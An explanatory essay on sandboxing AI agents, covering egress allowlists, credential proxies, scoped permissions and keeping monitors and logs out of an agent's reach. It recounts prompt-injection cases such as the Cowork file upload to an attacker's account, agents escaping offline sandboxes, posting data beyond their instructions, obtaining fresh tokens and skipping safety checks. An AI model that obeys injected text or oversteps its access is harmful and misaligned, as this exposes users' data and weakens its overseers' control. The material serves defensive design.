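Anthropic's *Self-hosted sandboxes* describes a setup in which the customer runs a program called a worker, which watches a queue at Anthropic. When a session starts, the worker claims it and downloads the agent's skills and memories. Claude runs at Anthropic, and its weights stay there. When Claude requests a tool call, the worker runs it locally and sends the result back to Anthropic. An always-on worker needs only outgoing connections, so the customer doesn't have to open its network to incoming traffic.

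Anthropic says in its announcement that files and repositories don't leave the customer's perimeter. This is true of the stored files, but the text of any document Claude reads still goes to Anthropic, as it would with any other sandbox. Anthropic keeps transcripts until the customer deletes them. Self-hosting a sandbox lets a company control where code runs and what it can connect to, and files that Claude never opens stay inside the company's perimeter.

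The customer also becomes responsible for the boundary. According to the June 2026 version of Anthropic's *Self-hosted sandboxes*, the simplest worker runs tool calls directly in a folder on its own host. For stronger isolation, the customer can start a fresh container for each session, with its own file system and network rules. Anthropic tells customers to keep their main API key off the worker's host, because tool calls could read it there. The worker still needs a key for its queue, and the June example passes that key into each session's container. The sandbox therefore holds a credential, but one limited to the queue rather than the customer's whole account.

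OpenAI has a close equivalent in its Agents API. OpenAI's *Architecture* describes a hosted Codex harness that can work with no sandbox, one OpenAI manages, or one the customer provides. In the last case, a program called an executor runs the commands on the customer's side. Tools that are functions in the customer's application run there whichever sandbox the customer picks. OpenAI keeps the session state in every case, and warns that a self-hosted sandbox doesn't make the service eligible for its zero-data-retention terms.

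Anthropic now also lets customers run the whole Managed Agents service on their own infrastructure, and its usual statement that the service cannot offer zero data retention does not apply to that version. For a company mainly concerned about the transcript, this is the better first option to consider, because moving only the sandbox does not address that concern.

### Claude Code sends only shell commands inside

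Claude Code on a developer's laptop also runs its harness outside the sandbox, but much less of its work happens inside the sandbox. In Managed Agents, Claude runs code and edits files there, whereas Claude Code's built-in sandbox covers only shell commands. File tools, MCP servers and hooks run on the host. The operating system enforces the limits on shell commands, while the harness allows or blocks file edits through its own permission system.

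Even sandboxed shell commands can, by default, read nearly the whole computer, according to Anthropic's *Sandboxing* as of May 2026. That includes keys stored far from the project, unless the user denies access to them. Preventing a command from sending such a key elsewhere therefore depends largely on the network block.

Anthropic reports that this sandbox reduced permission prompts by 84%, which measures interruptions to the user rather than attacks prevented. In one of the sandbox's two modes, commands that stay inside it run without a prompt, so the user sees one mainly when something needs to reach outside the sandbox.

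When Anthropic launched the feature, its *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) promised that "even a successful prompt injection is fully isolated". In its current guide to sandbox environments, Anthropic is more cautious and says that the shell sandbox alone is not sufficient for fully unattended runs.

The reason is mostly that the sandbox doesn't cover the file tools or MCP servers. When a developer is at the keyboard, permission prompts cover them instead. If the developer turns the prompts off and leaves, those tools keep running on the host, and the operating system does not confine them. Auto mode's classifier gives some protection, but Anthropic describes it as a check on individual actions, not an isolation boundary.

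The sandbox also lets some commands run outside it, which makes sense only if somebody is watching. When a command fails because of the sandbox, Claude may ask to run it again outside, and the user has to agree. Anthropic acknowledges that a persuasive injected prompt or a tired user's approval can get the harness to run something without the sandbox. Docker doesn't work inside the sandbox, so Anthropic suggests listing Docker commands as exceptions. If the sandbox can't start, perhaps because a Linux package is missing, Claude Code by default shows a warning and runs commands without it. An administrator can turn off the retries and make a missing sandbox a fatal error. Anyone planning to leave the agent unattended should change both settings, even inside an outer container.

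Approval prompts can't substitute for a missing boundary either. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (October 2026) points out that the two controls fail separately. A perfectly isolated process can delete work inside its own folder, which is a permission failure, and no approval policy can contain a process once it has escaped. The paper therefore objects to product descriptions that mention a single "security layer", since a reader can't tell which failure the layer is meant to prevent.

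Codex works similarly on a laptop, though its coverage differs somewhat. In January, Bolin described the sandbox as covering only the shell tool, but OpenAI's *Sandbox* describes limits on both Codex's built-in file operations and the commands it starts. In the default mode for local work, Codex can edit files and run routine commands in the workspace, and OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* says network access stays off unless the user enables it. Codex always asks before calling an MCP tool labeled as destructive. This helps prevent accidents, but the tool supplies the label, so a badly written or malicious tool can omit it.

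### When a program outside trusts a file from inside

A coding agent needs to write files, and on a laptop, other programs read the same files. The code editor looks for a Python installation in the project, a Git extension scans the repository, and a task runner loads the project's list of tasks. These programs run outside the sandbox with the user's full permissions. If one of them runs something the agent wrote, that code also runs outside the sandbox, even though the sandbox worked as designed.

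In July 2026, the security company Pillar published seven findings about four coding tools: Cursor, OpenAI's Codex, and Google's Gemini CLI and Antigravity. Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel (2026) report in *The Week of Sandbox Escapes* that the agent almost never had to break the sandbox itself. All seven findings involve ways around a product's restrictions, and most end with code running outside the sandbox.

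| Product | Part of the boundary that failed | Vendor's response |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cursor | The Python extension, outside the sandbox, trusted a file the agent could change | Cursor fixed it |
| Cursor | The Git extension, outside the sandbox, trusted project data the agent could write | Cursor patched it in version 3.0.0 |
| Cursor | The host ran commands from a settings file in the project | Cursor patched it in version 3.0.0 |
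| Codex CLI | The list of commands that skip approval went by a command's name alone | OpenAI patched it in version 0.95.0 and paid a high-severity bounty |
| Codex, Cursor and Gemini CLI | The agent could reach a privileged service on the host | The vendors fixed it |
| Antigravity | The sandbox's rules left some features of macOS open | Google accepted the report but lowered its severity |
| Antigravity | The host ran a task file from the project | Google accepted the report but lowered its severity |

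Cohen and colleagues sum up the problem as agents writing files that the host later trusts. By their own descriptions, this closely fits four of the seven cases: the three that affect only Cursor and the task file in Antigravity. The other three are more familiar mistakes: an incomplete blocklist, an overly crude approval rule, and a powerful service left within reach. Pillar sells a product that watches for programs running files an agent wrote, so it has an interest in describing all seven this way. But four cases in two products show that the problem is real, and Techzine's *Researchers bypass sandbox security in Cursor, Codex, and Gemini CLI* notes that another security company, Cymulate, had described a similar pattern earlier in the year.

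Google lowered the severity because an attack would need social engineering or a developer who trusts a malicious repository. The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them* reports that Google left both Antigravity flaws unpatched, and gives Pillar's reply that trusting a poisoned repository is an everyday risk with these tools. Pillar's argument seems stronger. Developers open other people's code all the time, and a sandbox exists largely to protect them when that code is hostile. Google is right that the attacker needs some luck, and that makes fixing the flaw less urgent, but it doesn't justify leaving it unpatched.

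Claude Code, which is not one of the four tools, has had a related problem. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received three reports of flaws that let code from a project run before the user had agreed to trust the folder. Anthropic fixed them by making Claude Code wait for the user's answer before reading the project's settings.

Putting the whole agent in a container doesn't remove this risk if the container shares the project folder with the host, because the developer's editor will still open the files. Managed Agents is less exposed during a session because its harness gets text back from the sandbox and doesn't need to run the files there. The risk returns when somebody takes the finished code out of the sandbox and builds it on another machine. OpenAI tells developers to review an agent's output before moving it out of the sandbox, which is good advice but hard to follow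 for a large change.

Cohen and colleagues recommend asking for explicit approval when an agent creates or changes a file that can start a program on the host. They also want helper programs to run under the same limits as the agent where possible. The second measure looks more dependable, since it doesn't rely on a person reading another prompt. It is also more work, because the programs that read a project on a developer's laptop include the editor and its extensions, and many are made by companies that didn't build the agent.

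## Restricting what the agent can reach on the network

If an agent's code gets onto the host through a file that another program trusts, it escapes the sandbox's network rules. This is one reason Anthropic says a sandbox needs both file isolation and network isolation. Without network isolation, the agent can send out anything it can read, and without file isolation, it can get a network connection by changing something that runs outside the sandbox.

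*Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk*, by NVIDIA's AI red team, lists three controls as mandatory: limiting network egress, blocking file writes outside the workspace, and blocking changes to the agent's configuration files wherever they are. It recommends but does not require limiting which files the agent can read. That ranking makes sense if the egress control works, because a secret that the agent can read but not send anywhere does little harm, but it looks too lenient if the egress control leaks.

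### How a proxy enforces an allowlist

A sandbox with default-deny egress blocks every outgoing connection unless an allowlist permits it. The allowlist usually contains domain names, and a proxy usually enforces it.

Commands in Claude Code's shell sandbox have no direct network connection. They can reach the network only through a local socket that leads to a proxy outside the sandbox. When a test script tries to download a library, for example, the proxy checks the site name in the request against the allowlist before opening a connection. If the name is new, Claude Code asks the user.

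The operating system applies the same restriction to any program the script starts. NVIDIA considers this essential, because an application that checks commands before they run has no control over what those commands start afterwards. Local Codex also applies its destination rules to such programs. But OpenAI documents network access and the proxy that restricts it as two separate settings, so a user who turns on access without the proxy presumably gets unrestricted access.

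Most web traffic is encrypted, so a proxy that doesn't decrypt it can't check its contents. Anthropic notes that Claude Code's built-in proxy doesn't decrypt traffic and filters requests by hostname. The code in the sandbox supplies that hostname, so hostile code can sometimes reach a site that isn't on the list of allowed sites. Docker describes the same weakness in its own sandboxes, which run agents in micro-VMs and filter their traffic through a proxy on the host. Docker calls it inherent to this kind of proxy and tells users to treat the micro-VM as the main protection.

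For stronger guarantees, Anthropic recommends a proxy that decrypts and inspects the traffic. This closes part of the gap, but programs in the sandbox have to accept the proxy's certificate, and some will reject it until someone configures them. The proxy also handles all the traffic in decrypted form, which makes it a more attractive target.

### The route to the model

If the whole agent runs inside the sandbox, the builder can't block all network access unless the model also runs there. Browser Use and OpenShell give model calls a separate route, so neither needs a general connection to the model provider. A simpler set-up puts the provider's domain on the allowlist, but this lets the agent reach everything else the provider offers at that domain.

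With tool-call isolation, the harness calls the model from outside the sandbox, so the sandbox may need no network access. Sorting a spreadsheet or running tests on local files, for example, doesn't require a connection.

An agent may still be able to reach the network even if its sandbox has no network access. The harness may offer the model a tool that fetches web pages and runs outside the sandbox, and the model can put text it read inside the sandbox into a request made through that tool. A builder who chooses tool-call isolation therefore has to apply network rules to the harness's tools as well. Anthropic says that Claude Code and Claude Cowork route tool calls through proxies that enforce such rules.

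These proxies can also inspect responses before the model reads them. An allowlist doesn't do this, and an approved site can carry hostile text. Anthropic gives the example of a README file on GitHub with hidden instructions. A small, fast model can do the inspection, but it adds some delay and misses some hostile text.

Under either placement, whatever the agent reads still goes to the model provider, unless the organisation runs the model itself.

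### The Cowork leak through an approved domain

Claude Cowork can't work without Anthropic's API, so its allowlist included api.anthropic.com. That address also hosts the Files API, which lets any Anthropic customer upload files to their own account. An outside party reported that this access was enough to get a user's files out of Cowork's virtual machine.

In the reported case, the workspace contained a malicious file with hidden instructions and a key to the attacker's Anthropic account. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded other files from the workspace to that account. The proxy allowed the upload because the destination was on its allowlist.

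Anthropic's custom allowlist proxy applied its rule correctly, but the rule covered only where the traffic went, not whose account received it. Anthropic can therefore fairly write that the sandbox worked perfectly and, later, that the proxy was the piece that failed. Anthropic also says that its defences in the model had nothing unusual to detect.

Anthropic now suggests thinking of each allowlist entry as a grant of capabilities, because the agent can use every function behind an approved domain. It had previously thought of the allowlist as a filter on destinations. A builder may add github.com so that the agent can download libraries, but anyone with an account can also publish text there. Both Anthropic and Docker use GitHub as their example of a domain broad enough to let data out.

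According to *A sandbox is only as closed as what an AI agent can reach* (2026), by the code-hosting company GitLab, an allowlist also lets the agent reach whatever is reachable from any destination it takes over. This happened at OpenAI in July 2026, when agents got out of otherwise offline sandboxes through an internal package server that OpenAI had let the sandboxes contact. The functions that an allowlist entry exposes therefore include those that exist only because of a bug, which nobody can list in advance.

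### The repair, and why it sits inside the virtual machine

Anthropic fixed the leak with a second proxy that intercepts and decrypts traffic to Anthropic's API. The proxy passes a request only if it carries the token that Cowork gave to that virtual machine, so it rejects requests with any other key, including an attacker's. It also blocks headers that would make Anthropic's servers fetch material from elsewhere for the agent.

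Anthropic put the proxy that does this check inside the virtual machine because traffic there is identifiable as coming from a Cowork session, and it is clear which token that session should be using. Anthropic's own servers can't distinguish a Cowork request from any other customer's, so an upload with the attacker's key looks like an ordinary customer saving a file to their own account.

This reasoning rules out putting the proxy on the servers, but not on the user's computer just outside the virtual machine. A proxy there could presumably also tell which traffic came from Cowork, and it would be much harder for code inside the virtual machine to tamper with. Anthropic says that some of Cowork's protections depend on the virtual machine's own kernel, and that only those enforced outside the virtual machine would survive an agent taking full control of it. A proxy inside the virtual machine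 presumably belongs to the weaker group. The July 2026 demonstration by Accomplish AI relied on a flaw in that same kernel, so the risk is realistic. The repair also adds another custom component to Cowork, and Cowork's failures have been in its custom components.

It is still a clear improvement, because an attacker would now have to both mislead the model and defeat the proxy to misuse the approved domain in the same way.

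### A filtering flaw in Vercel Sandbox

Vercel, which sells sandboxes to developers, keeps its network filter out of the agent's reach. Each sandbox is a micro-VM, and IT Brief New Zealand reports that the firewall runs on the host outside it. Vercel assumes that the code inside is hostile and may control the guest kernel. The firewall intercepts outgoing connections and name lookups, checks them against permitted domains and address ranges, and can add credentials to outgoing requests. In August 2026, Vercel invited researchers to break this boundary in a million-dollar challenge and promised to fix any confirmed flaws.

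In October, the AI security startup AIR announced a flaw in the filtering. Smalley (2026) reports in *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape* that an agent could send data to an unapproved server through an approved one. The sandbox never contacted the unapproved server directly, so the traffic looked normal to the firewall.

AIR's co-founder Niv Hoffman told Smalley that Vercel needed time because it was not yet clear how to patch the flaw. Vercel did not immediately respond to Smalley's request for comment. AIR had no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw but couldn't rule it out. AIR has a commercial interest in alarming findings about agents, but Vercel's reported reply suggests that the flaw is real.

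The firewall was in the right place, but it still allowed something Vercel didn't want to allow. GitLab recommends limiting what an approved service can itself contact, so that a package server, for example, can reach only the registries it serves. This is good advice for services a company runs, but it doesn't help with somebody else's server, which will usually have an open connection to the internet.

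### OpenAI's September 2026 pause

Before a program connects to a site, it normally uses the Domain Name System (DNS) to translate the site's name into a numerical address. This lookup is also a network message, so a sandbox that filters only web traffic can leave the agent a way to send data out. NVIDIA recommends that sandboxes send DNS lookups only to designated, trusted servers.

In September 2026, an OpenAI agent in a training run was working on a search task that was supposed to use a stored copy of the web. According to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), a hole in the DNS filtering let the agent reach the public internet, where it used a chatbot service. IANS dates the incident to September 20, while a Reuters report carried by KSL gives September 2.

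In arguing that the run was safe, OpenAI had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would catch any attempt that succeeded. OpenAI stopped the run, then paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools, until it had confirmed the fix and tested the system further.

Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, links the pause to a different set of events, which OpenAI had disclosed hours earlier. Over the summer, its agents had gone beyond their instructions while searching US government websites. The report that IANS quotes attributes the pause to the DNS gap, but the government incidents are still relevant to egress because they involved sites the agents were meant to visit. In one case, agents took public information from the Securities and Exchange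 Commission and posted it elsewhere on the internet without being asked. A list of sites approved for reading would not have been enough unless it also blocked posting.

KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reports that OpenAI resumed training on October 1 and now bars internet access when it trains its most advanced models.

### How much to open, and what it costs

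The safest and simplest rule is to cut off the network entirely. This is the default for local Codex commands, and OpenAI's *Agent internet access* describes it as one of two basic settings for Codex in the cloud. Without network access, the agent can't install a missing library, look up current documentation or test its code against a live service. A builder can partly make up for this by installing the libraries the agent is likely to need before it starts.

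OpenAI has gone much further for its own research. *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes building an offline world for models in training, which few other organisations could afford. When OpenAI had its strongest models attack the new boundaries, the models found new paths to the internet, so even a "no network" claim has to be tested. An agent that has to operate live websites, like Browser Use's, can't be taken offline this way.

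A short allowlist restores most of the network access a coding agent needs. Codex in the cloud offers a preset list of sites that developers commonly use to download and build software, and users can add to it or start from an empty list. The drawback is mostly maintenance, because the list grows each time a build fails on a library from an unlisted site and somebody adds that site. Under deadline pressure, people tend to add a whole domain when the agent needs only one page of it. A domain can include much more than that page, as the Cowork leak showed.

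Checks on identity and function narrow each allowlist entry. Cowork's token check restricts identity by letting the agent use the API only as itself. Codex in the cloud can restrict function by allowing only the types of web request meant for reading. Anthropic's cloud version of Claude Code sends Git traffic through a proxy that checks, among other things, that the agent pushes changes only to the branch configured for the session. GitLab suggests blocking a package server's administrative functions, since a program that only downloads packages doesn't need them. A proxy can also cap how much data leaves, which matters most for large files such as a model's weights.

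These checks take more work than an allowlist because somebody has to understand each service and update the rules when it changes. They also block legitimate tasks. An agent restricted to reading can't file a bug report or query the many services that require a different type of request. Read-only rules can also fail because some websites don't cleanly separate reading from writing. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions* (2026) reports that OpenAI agents posted on a public wiki from a supposedly read-only environment. The work still seems worthwhile for services that handle valuable data, but if a site has only public documentation, it may be easier to keep a copy inside the sandbox.

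A person can be asked to approve connections that the rules don't cover. When Claude Code's sandbox blocks a connection, the user can refuse it, allow it once or permanently add the destination to the configuration. NVIDIA's red team objects to remembered approvals because an attacker can later exploit a permission that the user gave for a good reason. It wants the user to decide every time, and a company-wide list of forbidden destinations that no user can override.

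Fresh decisions mean more prompts, and users get less careful as prompts add up, as they did in Anthropic's August test. NVIDIA's answer is to cover routine traffic with a tight allowlist and keep approvals as a rarely used fallback, which is probably the only way its rule can work. The agent also has to wait until somebody answers each prompt. In an unattended session nobody will, so it makes more sense for the proxy to refuse anything unlisted and record the refusal, and for the developer to decide the next morning whether the list was too short.

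## Keeping credentials out of the agent's reach

An allowlist does little to protect a credential for a service the agent has to use. An agent that works on GitHub needs GitHub on its list, and Microsoft's *If you want a secure AI agent, start restricting its environment* (2026) points out that the places a thief would send a stolen credential are often places the agent must reach. Builders therefore also try to keep the credential away from the agent.

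Someone can steal a credential by copying it, then use it elsewhere, perhaps long after the session has ended. An agent can also misuse a credential that stays in place, and it may do so without ever seeing it. If a proxy adds a database password to every query an agent sends, the agent can't leak the password, but it can still delete the customer table.

Protection against credential theft can also be partial. In *Inside the lethal trifecta*, an article for the security company Sophos, McKerchar distinguishes keeping a credential out of the text sent to the model provider from keeping it away from the machine where the agent runs. A harness can keep the key out of that text by having another process fill it in after the model has chosen a tool. To keep the key away from the agent's machine, that process must run somewhere the agent's code can't reach.

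### Ways to withhold the real credential

When Managed Agents sets up a sandbox, it uses the repository's access token to copy the code in, then connects the token to the local Git settings so Claude can pull and push without handling it. Normally, writing a token into Git's settings leaves it in a file that any command can read. Anthropic says no token is reachable from the sandbox, but its post doesn't explain how the Git setup achieves this. The method also limits misuse somewhat if the token covers only that repository.

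For other services, Managed Agents has a vault, a store of credentials outside the sandbox. When Claude calls an MCP tool, the request goes to a proxy along with a token that identifies the session. The proxy fetches the real credential from the vault and calls the service. The credential never reaches the harness, which makes this stricter than ordinary tool-call isolation, where the harness usually holds credentials. According to Anthropic's *Authenticate with vaults*, each vault belongs to one end user. A company that builds a product on Managed Agents can attach Alice's vault to her session, so the agent acts under her account instead of a shared one.

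Many command-line programs don't use MCP and expect a key in an environment variable. A secret-injection proxy can serve these programs while the sandbox holds only a placeholder. The proxy replaces the placeholder with the real key when a request leaves for an approved host. Deno's *Security* describes a similar product and shows that a command printing the variable outputs only the placeholder.

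Anthropic's version lets the developer choose whether the proxy substitutes the key in a request's header, its body, or both, and the default is both. Most services read keys from the header, and Anthropic considers header-only substitution narrower because agents often assemble the body from whatever content they are working on. OpenAI's design is almost the same, with one list of hosts the sandbox may contact and another of hosts that may receive the secret. The second list takes exact host names without paths, so the proxy supplies the key for any function at a listed host.

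The list of approved hosts matters because, as McKerchar warns, the agent still writes the request, and a misled agent could make a generic proxy send the credential to an attacker's server. Anthropic allows an unrestricted setting for developers who can't list the hosts in advance, but strongly recommends against using it.

In Anthropic's vaults, a replacement key takes effect in running sessions, whereas OpenAI requires a new session for a credential of this kind. OpenAI also warns that deleting a credential from its vault doesn't stop a running session or revoke the original with the service that issued it. After a suspected leak, the developer also has to revoke the credential with that service.

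Claude Code's cloud sessions use a similar proxy for GitHub. Anthropic's *Configure cloud environments* says that the Git program inside the virtual machine holds a limited credential, which the proxy checks and swaps for the user's real token. Anthropic keeps that token encrypted on its own servers. The proxy also limits GitHub API requests to the repositories attached to the session. The breadth of the real token still matters, though. If a developer connects GitHub by sending Anthropic the token that GitHub's command-line tool already uses, Anthropic says that a session the developer starts can access any repository the token covers.

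As of July 2026, cloud sessions had no such protection for other services. There was no secrets store, so keys for those services had to be kept in ordinary environment variables, which every command Claude ran and everyone using the environment could read. Anthropic told users not to put keys there. Keys can also enter a session when Claude Code uploads a local repository instead of cloning it from GitHub. It leaves out uncommitted changes to files whose names suggest they contain keys, except on native Windows, where it uploads them. Anthropic leaves Git credentials to organisations that host the sessions themselves.

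Claude Cowork's first version kept the user's credentials in the host's keychain, the operating system's encrypted password store, and gave the virtual machine a session token that could be revoked without locking the user out. This token is a real credential, not a placeholder, so code inside the machine could steal it. The user is protected mainly because the token allows less than a full login and is easy to revoke. The method also requires strong isolation between the virtual machine and the host, which failed in Accomplish AI's July 2026 demonstration.

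### Credentials that work once

Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent limits each credential much further. It investigates and repairs faults in cloud systems, work that engineers call site reliability engineering. In the first design, the harness, the credentials and the code the model wrote shared one machine. When the agent's GitHub token expired during an early test, the agent obtained new tokens and saved them to disk. According to Microsoft, it could do this because it could read the file system that held the harness's login code.

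Microsoft moved the harness out of the sandbox and gave each agent a micro-VM for its tools. Programs in the micro-VM now receive a handle instead of a credential. For example, when the agent needs to push a change to one branch, Git asks for a login as usual and gets a handle. A proxy outside the sandbox accepts the handle only during that tool call and only for that repository and operation, then adds a short-lived credential to the request. The handle stops working after one use, so a copy of it is useless.

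Microsoft's product documentation is less clear about this. It calls credential theft "structurally impossible", but its descriptions of token handling conflict. In one step, an identity service issues a short-lived token to the tool's process, but according to another passage on the same page, tool code never handles tokens. If the first description is right, a real token is briefly inside the sandbox, and stealing it would be difficult and not very rewarding, but possible. According to the documentation, tokens for a single tool call work only once, while the agent's general identity tokens last about an hour.

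None of these methods covers a secret that arrives as data. In another early failure, the Azure agent found a credential in a customer's repository and copied it into its report and its long-term memory, where it added a reminder not to use it. The secret was now in two more places that nobody would think to check when replacing keys. Microsoft is testing a filter that removes secrets from tool output before the model reads it, though a filter can remove only the secrets it recognises. Anthropic's vaults have a related gap. If a program exchanges its stored secret for a temporary token, that token comes back into the sandbox unredacted. Anthropic advises developers to make the exchange themselves and put the token in the vault.

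### One hostile log file under five arrangements

Ubl and Arora wrote *Security boundaries in agentic architectures* (2026) for Vercel, which sells both sandboxes and secret injection. They describe an agent debugging a fault in production. The agent reads a log file containing an attacker's hidden instruction, disguised as a request for a connection test. To follow it, the agent would write and run a script that sends two key files to an outside server, one for logging in to other machines over SSH and one for Amazon's cloud. We assume that the model is fooled every time and runs the script.

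**No boundary.** The harness, the script and the key files share one machine, so the script sends both files to the attacker, who can use the keys from anywhere until someone replaces them. The attacker could also steal everything else the agent can read, including passwords in environment variables. The script could also misuse the keys on the spot, delete data or call any service it can reach. Ubl and Arora call this today's default, since the sandboxes that come with coding agents are often off.

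With **secret injection only**, everything stays on one machine, but the company moves its credentials to a proxy. The script finds no real keys to send, and the proxy won't add any to a request for the attacker's server. The attacker can still steal other data on the machine, along with any key the company forgot to move. Misuse also remains possible while the agent runs, because the proxy adds credentials to any request to an approved service, including harmful ones.

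This arrangement is harder to achieve in the article's example than Vercel suggests. Vercel's proxy inserts credentials into web request headers, but programs normally use both of these keys to compute signatures. Anthropic warns that signing with a placeholder produces an invalid signature, and gives Amazon's scheme as an example. OpenAI advises developers to keep such a key in their own application and give the agent a function that performs the operation. If the company running the agent instead leaves the key files in place so its tools keep working, the script can still steal the keys.

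With **one shared sandbox**, the harness and the generated code run together in a virtual machine, without a proxy. The script can't find the two key files unless someone has copied them there. But the harness needs its own credentials, perhaps a model key and a database password, and the script can steal those or act through them. A proxy would prevent the theft but not the misuse. Ubl and Arora object that a shared sandbox doesn't protect the agent from its own generated code. This is a fair criticism of an ordinary harness, but it applies less to Browser Use's, because its control plane leaves only a session token in the sandbox.

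**Separate machines.** The harness keeps its credentials on one machine, and the script runs on another that has none. The script can't steal or use a credential, but it can still send out the log file and any other data in the sandbox unless egress rules prevent it. The model can also still use the harness's own tools to do something harmful. This setup is a problem when generated code legitimately needs to call a service, for example to look up failed payments. It can't do that without a credential, so somebody will be tempted to copy one into the sandbox.

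With separate machines and secret injection, generated code can look up payments through the proxy, and a hostile script finds no key to steal. But if a hidden instruction asked for refunds through the same payment service, the proxy would supply the credential, and the refunds could go through.

Ubl and Arora rank this last arrangement as the most secure. It protects credentials from theft about as well as separate machines alone, but it is weaker against misuse, because generated code can act through credentials it otherwise couldn't use. It seems better to treat it as the safest way to give generated code access to a service, and to leave out the proxy when the code doesn't need that access.

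Vercel's proxy has another protection worth copying. The header it injects overwrites any header of the same name set by the sandboxed code, so the code can't use somebody else's key with that service. A proxy that did this for Anthropic's API would probably have stopped the Cowork leak, which depended on using an attacker's key at an approved domain.

### When the user delivers the attack

The attack in the log file relies on text from an outsider, but in Anthropic's February 2026 phishing exercise, the employee using Claude Code pasted in the harmful prompt. A researcher had sent it in what looked like an ordinary request from a colleague. The cloud credential leaked in 24 of 25 runs. All the runs used the same prompt, so this isn't a general success rate, but it does show that the first success wasn't due to chance.

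Anthropic says that a human contractor given these instructions would have done the same. The instructions looked like routine work, and any approval request would presumably have gone to the employee who had just pasted them in.

The environment failed by letting Claude read the file containing the credential and by allowing the upload over the network. Restricting either file access or outbound traffic would have stopped the upload, regardless of what the user or the model intended. By default, Claude Code's shell sandbox mainly restricts network access, so a developer who wants both protections has to deny access to the folders that hold keys.

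Vaults and proxies keep the real credential off the machine. This protects it as a file limit would, but nobody has to remember which folders to deny. A short-lived credential would not have prevented the theft, but it would have given a thief less time to use it. Neither measure would have helped if the pasted prompt had told Claude to delete cloud servers it had permission to manage. Only narrower permissions or a separate check on the action could limit such misuse of an approved service.

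After the exercise, staff shared the working prompt in Anthropic's internal Slack for discussion, and someone noticed that some of the company's agents read Slack. Anthropic added a marker to the thread to detect whether an agent picked up the prompt.

### How much narrow permissions help

Anthropic doesn't rely on narrow permissions in Managed Agents, on the grounds that nobody can be sure what Claude can't do with a limited token. This reasoning holds for theft, because an agent can't steal a credential it can't reach, however capable the model becomes. But moving the credential doesn't prevent misuse, since the agent can still act through it.

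Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) reports that a man asked his AI assistant to move him up the waiting list for a class at an Australian gym, and the assistant removed a stranger from the list. The booking system did not check whether one customer was cancelling another's place. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD, 2026) adds that the man hadn't explicitly approved the removal and that the assistant couldn't reverse it.

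The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI, 2026), an industry group, argues that no isolation boundary would have helped, because the agent had legitimate access to the booking system and did not break out of any boundary. Its permission covered which functions it could call, but not whose bookings it could change. CoSAI wants every permission to specify who is acting, what they may do, to which resource and under what conditions.

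CoSAI's *Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026) applies this to an agent that reads invoices, checks them against purchase orders and pays small ones automatically. When an accounts employee starts a session, the agent receives a token that names both the employee and the agent. The token might let the agent view invoices and propose payments for certain cost centres. The example payment rule also requires that the employee be an accounts analyst, the amount be no more than 5,000, the supplier be on an approved list and a risk score be below 70. An instruction hidden in an invoice could not make the agent pay a supplier that isn't on the list, even though the agent has a valid credential.

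Anthropic's objection has less force against this kind of rule. The payment service checks the facts of each payment, so its limits don't depend on how clever the model is. But the example rule would still allow a hundred payments of 5,000 to approved suppliers, a total of half a million. CoSAI relies on monitoring to detect a sudden rise in payments, but a cap on the total would be firmer. In an October 2026 guide to tool permissions, Microsoft sets this type of cap for an invoice agent, which may read no more than 20 invoices per run.

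Limiting an action to a purpose is harder. CoSAI suggests that a token could carry a statement of intent, such as processing an invoice. But if the agent supplies that statement, a misled agent can declare the approved purpose and do something else. The purpose should come from the user's request or from the program that started the session, and the builder has to turn it into a limit that software can enforce. In Ubl and Arora's example, an agent helping one customer should get a tool that reaches only that customer's data. If the tool accepted any customer number, an injected instruction could change the number.

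For sensitive services, McKerchar recommends going further and having a separate program hold the credential and make each call in a fixed format, so the agent chooses only the tool and a few values. This prevents the agent from choosing the address or headers, but it also prevents it from exploring an unfamiliar service, and someone has to define every tool in advance. McKerchar suggests starting with the three to five most sensitive connections, which seems a realistic amount of work. He also notes that a misled agent can still abuse a tool without having the credential, so these tools need narrow permissions too.

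Such limits also work only if the service supports them. The gym customer could hardly have given his assistant a credential limited to his own bookings, because the booking system didn't enforce that distinction. With a service like that, the user can only withhold access or insist on approving changes.

An agent can take the wrong action even when its permissions are carefully limited. The Azure agent had instructions to run five safety checks before shutting down a virtual machine. In one run, a logging service failed after the third check, and the agent shut the machine down anyway because the situation resembled an earlier one. It had the authority to do so, and the purpose was legitimate. Microsoft is building a separate check of the operation, its target and whether the evidence is current, but describes this as the least settled part of its design.

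Microsoft says that, for now, the agent reads data on its own, needs human approval for every change and cannot delete anything. This is safe as long as the person approving pays attention. According to the documentation, if the agent's own identity lacks permission for an operation, the user can approve running it with their own credentials. Microsoft says it doesn't keep those credentials afterwards, so the extra authority lasts for only one operation, but a user can still grant it with a careless click.

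Narrow permissions also matter when a credential is stolen. CoSAI says that a static database password and a reusable network key increased the damage in the July 2026 incident. A builder who has put every credential behind a proxy still has reason to limit what each one can do and how long it lasts, because the proxy could fail, and the agent could make a mistake even when the proxy works.

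## Keeping monitors, logs and permission rules out of the agent's reach

When an agent misuses a service it has permission to use, the agent's owner needs a log to discover the misuse and a monitor to intervene. The log, the monitor and the permission rules that might have blocked the action are all software. If the agent's code can write to any of them, the agent can hide a mistake or give itself permission to repeat it.

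An agent could tamper with the record of its actions, the program that reads that record, the rules for what it may do, or the mechanism for stopping it. Published designs differ in where they put each of these.

| Target | Design | Where it is | Can code in the sandbox write to it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Record | Managed Agents | A store outside the harness and the sandbox | Not directly, because the harness writes the entries |
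| Record | Browser Use | The control plane's database | Presumably, if it gets hold of the session token |
| Record | Codex CLI | A database file on the user's machine | Only if the sandbox leaves that file writable |
| Monitor | Claude Code's auto mode | A second model, outside the sandbox | No, though the agent writes the tool calls it reviews |
| Rules | Claude Code | Settings files in the project and the home folder | Not to the files on a protected list |
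| Rules | OpenShell | A gateway outside the sandbox | No |
| Power to stop | Browser Use | The company, which can kill the micro-VM | No |
| Power to stop | Claude Code | The user at the keyboard | No |

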